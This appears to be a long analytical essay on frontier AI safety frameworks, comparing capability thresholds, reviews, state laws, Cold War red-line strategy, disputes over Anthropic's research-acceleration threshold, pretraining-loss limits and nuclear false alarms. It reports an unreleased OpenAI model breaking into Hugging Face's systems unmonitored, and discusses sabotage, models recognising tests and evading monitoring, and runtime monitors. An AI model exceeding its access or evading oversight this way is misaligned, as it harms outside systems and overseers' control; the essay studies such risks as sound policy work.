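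Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ mainly in whom the model would help. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, from a pool of a few hundred leading specialists, to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and a weapon at least as harmful as Covid-19.

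The sabotage threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are skilled enough at subterfuge to make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model might therefore be below the threshold when Anthropic finishes training it, then cross the threshold once staff let it help build its successor.

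Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research and further acceleration is likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met this threshold.

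For each threshold, the policy sets out Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could not do so either. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and get better at finding flaws in its safeguards. Anthropic treats the industry-wide recommendations as a goal and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

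The policy is most specific about procedure. Staff experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report.

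Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The chapter builds its case from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. This reasoning gives outsiders more to examine than a bare announcement that a model was at ASL-3.

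OpenAI's framework is closer to a traditional alert system, because its two levels change what the company may do. A High rating blocks release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model, because OpenAI reasons that such a model could do severe harm from inside the company. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

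*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had named its top level, Critical, but had not yet specified the responses to it. This gap began to matter on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company applied stricter controls as a precaution and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to any model.

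By then OpenAI had decided to revise the framework. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one, with safeguards across training as well as release. The existing framework gave staff a threshold to test against and a reason to slow down, but they still had to design much of the response in the weeks after the alarm.

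Google DeepMind handles early warning more explicitly than the other two. Its testers set an early-warning threshold below each critical capability level. When a model reaches that threshold, staff assess how close the critical level is and prepare a response. If the model reaches the critical level, a governance body must accept a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release. The framework also recommends how strongly to secure the model's weights at each critical level.

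### What outside reviewers have found

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would stop development.

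That second finding is surprising, because a promise to stop under some conditions was a standard part of these documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists halting conditions among the features that company policies share. The two findings are compatible because a company can promise to halt if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do, without specifying which capabilities count or who will judge the safeguards.

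The grades assess written policies, and a company with a vague policy may behave better than one with a precise policy. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's decision to revise its framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* looked at the same frameworks more broadly and found that they differ in the risks they cover and how they define thresholds, and that there is limited evidence of how well they work in practice.

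Reviewers learn more when a company lets them see its internal evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they affected its findings.

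Britain's AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. A system that checks a model mainly before release will miss harm the model does while its developer is still training or testing it.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. When a tiered system bases monitoring on a model's estimated capability and the estimate is too low, the model will also lack the safeguards that might have revealed the mistake.

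### What governments require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law lets companies design their own risk management but has them disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, because legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed.

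Under the act, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including any thresholds it has chosen for itself, and how it will apply safeguards and respond to serious incidents. The developer must publish any material change to the framework, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

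New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

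The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign the code define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities. They must define at least one tier above any the model has reached, which is the kind of commitment Anthropic dropped from its policy in 2025. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards when they put it on the market. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some injuries.

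These laws have led companies to keep more than one set of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own decisions. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the Frontier Governance Framework depends on thresholds of computing power. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. An outsider checking whether a company has broken a promise must first find out which document contains the promise and whether a regulator can enforce that document.

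### Incident levels and public alert scales

China's emergency plan for AI has four phases, from preparation before an incident to review afterwards, and sorts incidents by severity. These severity levels differ from capability thresholds because they measure harm that has happened or is under way. A model could cross every threshold in a company's framework without causing an incident, and a fairly weak model could cause a serious one if enough people relied on it. Severity levels are useful for deciding how many officials to alert and how far up to report an incident, but developers cannot use them to decide when to strengthen safeguards in advance.

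American agencies are taking a similar approach, but only as advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers set criteria for scoring the severity of incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls without being told to. It also covers near misses, which can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt.

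Others want a single official scale for the models themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, and publish them within six months. The proposal is modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that inspired Anthropic's ASLs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies.

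Nobody can currently translate OpenAI's "Critical" into one of Anthropic's thresholds. A common scale would solve this, and a similar problem led the Joint Chiefs to create DEFCON. However, a hazard category is a standing classification that determines how the owner of a dangerous facility should protect it, whereas an alert level can change overnight and requires immediate action.

There are also proposals for a public AI alert scale that would move up and down like DEFCON, but they generally lack the command structure and response procedures that gave DEFCON its effect. An order to go to DEFCON 3 came through a chain of command, and each SAC wing had a checklist to follow when it arrived. An AI alert would need someone with the authority to raise it, and a similar checklist for each developer, cloud provider and government agency that received it. Without these, a higher alert level might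 alarm the public while leaving every company free to decide whether to act.

### Deadlines, drills and stand-down

Like an alert system, company frameworks describe levels or thresholds in advance, and those from Anthropic and OpenAI also name the people or groups who decide. The frameworks give much less detail on how quickly staff must act, how they practise and how they return to normal.

SAC's bombers had a 15-minute limit, but most deadlines in Anthropic's policy are for documents. If the company determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. The policy sets no deadline for installing stronger safeguards after a model crosses a threshold.

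OpenAI has introduced much shorter deadlines since the Hugging Face breach, but they apply to what a model does while it is running. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems, which aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. In November OpenAI also described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

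Drills are harder to find. Anthropic's policy provides for testing its safeguards by attacking them, and for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures. Neither would show how the chief executive, the security team and the staff running a model would cope if it suddenly crossed a capability threshold on a weekend. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers run incident drills and simulations, but their guidance is voluntary.

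Anthropic's policy also has no general procedure for standing down. For the lower weapons threshold, it commits the company to maintain or improve its protections. That is sensible if the danger is permanent, but it leaves open what should happen if better tests show that a model never crossed the threshold.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to resume work it had paused after the breach. It had stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it examined each workload separately before letting it restart. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should be required to prepare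 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind, and said it was working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

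## How precise should a threshold be?

A sharp threshold makes a crossing hard to deny, but it also shows everyone how far they can go without triggering a response. Strategists argued over this trade-off during the Cold War, and AI developers now face a version of it. In the clearest example, Anthropic, its outside reviewer and independent commentators reached different conclusions during 2026 about whether the company had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

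### Focal points and the nuclear firebreak

Thomas Schelling's case for sharp lines starts with how people coordinate when they cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not agree on a plan beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These are focal points, which people choose because they expect others to choose them too.

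Enemies can use focal points to limit a war without negotiating. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the main powers in Europe kept off the battlefield in the Second World War. Each side could recognise "no gas" as a limit. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and the two sides had no way to reach the same answers.

The nuclear firebreak works the same way. Nuclear and conventional weapons overlap physically. In the early 1960s the US Army deployed a small nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the explosive force of only 10 to 20 tons of TNT, not far above the largest conventional bombs. President Eisenhower had said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use such weapons against military targets, as one would use a bullet. Schelling replied that the distinction rests on tradition. Governments treat nuclear weapons as different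 and expect others to do so, which makes "none" a limit both sides can find. If one side used a small nuclear weapon, neither would know what size the other considered too large.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan fought opponents that had no nuclear weapons. Both cases fit Schelling's account, but both governments also had reason to worry about the other superpower and to doubt that nuclear weapons would help them win.

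Sharp lines also protect against salami tactics, in which someone takes many small steps, none of them worth a response. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling imagined a child whose parents tell him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. His parents never see a change large enough to object to, and eventually he is swimming. They could have enforced a rule against touching the water, but "don't go in too far" would have started an argument at every step.

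AI development can produce the same result without anyone intending it. Each new model is somewhat more capable than the last, so testers who compare it only with its predecessor may never find a jump that seems to justify stronger safeguards. To measure the total increase, they need to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

### The case for vagueness

A government that says exactly what it will defend also signals what it may leave undefended. In a January 1950 speech, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that ran through Japan and the Philippines and left out South Korea. North Korea invaded the South in June. Acheson's critics blamed the speech, but historians disagree about how much it influenced Stalin, who approved the invasion and was encouraged by the recent Communist victory in China.

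A precise capability threshold can have a similar effect. If a particular test score triggers expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason to release models that score just below it, or to put less effort into measuring a model's full ability. Vague wording makes this harder to plan, because the developer cannot be sure which results will trigger the safeguards.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave another reason for caution in *The Commitment Trap* (2000). Leaders may make a threat to deter an enemy without intending to carry it out. But if the enemy goes ahead anyway, the leaders will look weak unless they act, so they may do something they would have rejected had they not made the threat.

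Sagan was writing about hints by the United States that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would pay a "terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Bush had privately decided against nuclear retaliation. Iraq did not use the weapons, but it set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and the United States did not respond with anything close to the punishment Bush had implied. Sagan thought a later president might feel bound to follow through on such a hint, so he recommended threatening a devastating conventional response instead.

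This is an argument against making threats one would not want to carry out, and it only partly supports vagueness. Bush's letter was quite specific about what Iraq must not do but vague about what would follow. Sagan argued that even this calculated ambiguity could commit the United States, because everyone understood the hint.

The trap is also different for an AI developer. Sagan feared that a president would start a nuclear war to protect American credibility, whereas a developer that feels bound to delay a model mainly loses time and money. If-then commitments are supposed to create this pressure to delay. Anthropic argues that pausing could cause harm, because if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument supports making the response depend on what competitors do, but it doesn't justify being vague about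 when a model becomes dangerous.

### How red lines fail

Sharpness alone does not make a line hard to get around. In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman studied how states gain ground by working around one another's red lines instead of openly crossing them. He found four weaknesses that they exploit:

- An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish it from others nearby, so an adversary can cross it slightly and propose the new position as the limit.
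- An imprecise line leaves people unsure which actions would cross it.
- An incomplete line leaves open another way to reach the same goal.
- An unverifiable line is one that an adversary can cross without others being able to establish that it has.

Altman's main case is the Berlin blockade. After the Second World War, American, British and French troops occupied the western part of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Soviet leaders wanted the troops out but knew that attacking them might start a war. In April 1948 Soviet officials began demanding to inspect Allied military trains. In June they cut off road, rail and canal traffic, at first citing "technical difficulties".

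The Western line against attacking troops was precise, and any violation would have been obvious, but it did not clearly cover an attempt to starve West Berlin. The Western powers also had no written guarantee of access by land. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, proposed sending an armed convoy up the motorway, but officials in Washington feared that it would leave the United States to fire the first shot.

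The Western powers then found a gap too. The four occupying powers had agreed in writing in 1945 on three air corridors to Berlin, so the Americans and British supplied the city by air. To stop them, Soviet forces would have had to shoot down unarmed transport aircraft. They harassed the flights but shot none down, and lifted the blockade in May 1949. Each side had forced the other to choose between backing down and starting a war, without crossing the line the other cared about most.

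### Defining "twice as fast"

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test of Altman's categories because the company has worked unusually hard to define it. The threshold addresses the worry that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that other dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The February 2026 rewrite described this acceleration as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or merely doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of capabilities.

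The present wording dates from July 2026. The acceleration part of the definition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities advancing as much in one year as they normally would in two. The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

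Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which the computing power used for training triples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years produce an 81-fold increase, so doubling the rate of progress means reaching 81-fold in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of normal algorithmic progress.

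Researchers' productivity would have to increase by more than the pace of algorithmic progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a simple economic model that assumes algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' labour and to the square root of computing power for experiments. If that computing power grows no faster than before, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones. She called the figure very uncertain, but noted that Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

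On these figures, the ambiguity in the February wording was serious. One reading required AI to double what researchers get done, and the other required a roughly tenfold increase. Anthropic could have met the lower standard long before the higher one, and two careful readers who agreed on all the evidence could have disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold.

### What each party concluded

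The evidence that Anthropic used to rule out a threshold crossing in early 2026 was weak. In February it acknowledged that confidently ruling one out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to reveal differences between models, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time.

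The most important question Anthropic asked was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised how Anthropic had asked it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 49 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

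Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no evidence that the company had pressed anyone to change their mind, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic also asked staff in the survey about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

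METR also had a more basic objection, that showing a model could not replace an entry-level researcher did not rule out an enormous speed-up in progress. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of use with no credible report of the model automating an important field. It recommended that future surveys include an answer close to "very unlikely", such as a chance below 1 percent, and that Anthropic track measures that would reveal acceleration earlier.

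By August, Anthropic's public risk report estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was more cautious. The central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator was 1.97 times the earlier pace, and thought the public version would have been more informative if it had called this roughly two.

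Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate, but readers could not tell from it that the estimate was just below the threshold. A sharp threshold encourages this sort of reporting, because "below" sounds reassuring whether the figure is 1.2 or 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

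METR's figure later in the year was just as close. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Part of the analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to an explanatory page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting models' scores over time, splitting the trend at a chosen model, fitting a straight line to each part and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

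Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

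The cause of the acceleration was also uncertain. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. Anthropic's August report had similarly described AI as a key factor in keeping progress fast, but probably not in speeding it up originally. Anthropic's policy does not explain how to treat an acceleration that begins for one reason and continues for another. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

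Cotra read the published findings alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

Anthropic reached its own decision a few days later. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

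These two statements are compatible, because the policy allows the company to act on an expectation. A threshold that relied only on observed benchmark scores would always trigger late, because the research behind the improvement is already over by the time scores show that progress has doubled. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. Anthropic did not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

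### Where Anthropic's threshold is weak

Altman's tests assume an adversary looking for gaps. Here the company sets the threshold, measures whether it has crossed it, and bears the consequences if it has. It therefore has a motive to interpret an unclear result in its own favour, though the November determination shows that it does not always do so.

The factor of two is arbitrary, because nothing special happens when AI progress reaches twice its old speed. A more natural line would be the point at which AI can replace all of a company's researchers, which is the other way to meet Anthropic's threshold. But METR's objection about partial automation suggests that a line there would come too late. Nuclear strategists were lucky that the obvious place for a firebreak was also a useful one, but AI developers may have to choose between a line that everyone recognises and one that gives enough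 warning.

Anthropic has made the definition more precise with each revision, though phrases such as "substantially attributable" still leave room for disagreement. The definition is also incomplete, because a developer that doubled its rate of progress by buying far more computing power might not meet it, even though dangerous capabilities would arrive just as quickly.

Verification is the most serious weakness. METR had better access than almost any outsider, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help competitors move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might teach other developers how to do it. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust either Anthropic's judgement or METR's.

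### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which every developer already tracks. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of either mean better predictions. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

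Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, roughly seven times as fast.

He suggested that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He acknowledged that results from different companies are hard to compare, that a given loss does not correspond to a particular danger, that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen,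 Lifland and Westover, 2026) pointed out that his post did not name anyone to judge whether a company had complied.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss "an excellent research tool" because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could therefore tell that a model was approaching a limit before finishing it.

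Kaplan also described three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises. One is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
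| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on loss alone would have missed most of what the company achieved in that time, including models that reason at length before answering.

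Kaplan's next objection was that developers can change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Larsen and colleagues gave an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z could still be extremely useful, but it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z. Since −log 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, so it would appear far from a limit on how low the loss may go. An auditor would notice this trick, but a developer could find subtler ones. It would also be hard to say whether some changes are tricks, such as a sincere decision to train models to predict several tokens at once.

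Finally, Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The West left a similar gap in Berlin, where its clear line against one kind of action led the other side to choose another. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

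They raised a further problem that would affect most attempts to slow AI down. While a limit was in force, companies would keep finding better algorithms that they could not fully use. If a company later broke the agreement, or if the limit ended, it could apply all of them at once and catch up quickly. They still supported a loss limit as part of a larger agreement, preferably one that also restricted algorithmic research. They thought obvious cheating would come to light and that developers could improve the standard over time.

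Kaplan proposed adding measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic intends to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others. For now, outsiders can compare how steeply each company's loss is falling, but not the losses themselves, because each company tests its models on its own code.

An auditor with access could measure loss fairly precisely, but no particular value marks the start of a danger. Anthropic's research acceleration threshold is tied much more closely to the event people fear, but is far harder to measure. Using several measures would make up for some of the weaknesses of each, provided that developers also agreed what to do when the measures gave conflicting results. Without such a rule, a company could cite whichever measure had not yet crossed its threshold.

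### Vague triggers, uncertain measurements and missing responses

People often call a threshold vague when the problem is in the measurement or the response. But the trigger in the February wording of Anthropic's threshold was vague, because readers could not tell whether "two years of progress" referred to capabilities or productivity. More data would not have settled that question, so Anthropic had to rewrite the definition.

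The dispute over whether progress had doubled was mostly about measurement. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, and treating the interval as a rough guide to the odds gives about an even chance that the true ratio was above 2. Changing the definition to "2.0 times" would not have helped. Better data would help, as would giving reviewers more access and publishing the estimate with its range instead of only whether it is above or below the threshold. The policy could also state how likely it must be that the threshold has been crossed before the company acts, which depends on how often the tests err in each direction.

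Leaving the response unspecified is a separate problem that better tests cannot fix. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner. The plans already in its policy did not commit the company to slow down by any particular amount. Pachocki's proposal does specify that developers must stop at the limit, but they would still have to agree on the milestone that allows them to continue.

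Some vagueness about the response can be useful against an adversary, as Bush hoped in 1991, because the other side may imagine the worst. But the engineers who secure a model's weights need to know what to do and by when. A developer could publish a precise trigger and keep some details of its security measures secret, while giving its own staff and outside reviewers the full plan.

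## What do nuclear false alarms teach about capability tests?

Even a developer with a perfectly clear threshold depends on tests that are sometimes wrong. Officers watching for missile attacks had the same problem, with only minutes to decide. In four well-known false alarms between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian officers held back because other evidence did not support the warning. Their experience supports checking each test against another that does not share its faults. It does little to justify delaying precautions until a model has certainly crossed the threshold, because a developer can reverse a mistaken precaution, unlike a missile launch.

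### How American officers judged a warning

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts of NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland compared what they could see. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could direct first steps to protect the forces. The third level, a missile attack conference, would include the president.

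Under White House notification rules published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference immediately became a missile attack conference, the last step, if NORAD had medium or high confidence in the warning.

Officers also compared the satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's motor, with the ground radars, which tracked the missile itself several minutes later. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a hot motor to a satellite, but it does not show up on radar as a moving object. In 1960 a radar in Greenland gave a false warning of an attack after picking up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A heat sensor would not register the moon as a rocket motor.

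Hart and Goldwater published the official counts:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers assessed 147 possible threats in eighteen months, or about one every four days, and none was an attack. The senators described keeping the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the officers with irrelevant detections as "a continuing problem".

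Two of the four threat assessment conferences were responses to the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Real objects prompted the other two. In October 1979 a spent rocket falling out of orbit looked like a submarine-launched missile on a radar in Oregon. Colonel William Odom, the White House aide who had criticised launch on warning, took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in training, and the early path of one was consistent with a target in the United States.

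GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The senators' count of four is probably right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers handled the incident without convening one.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing its new computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulated data had somehow entered the live warning display.

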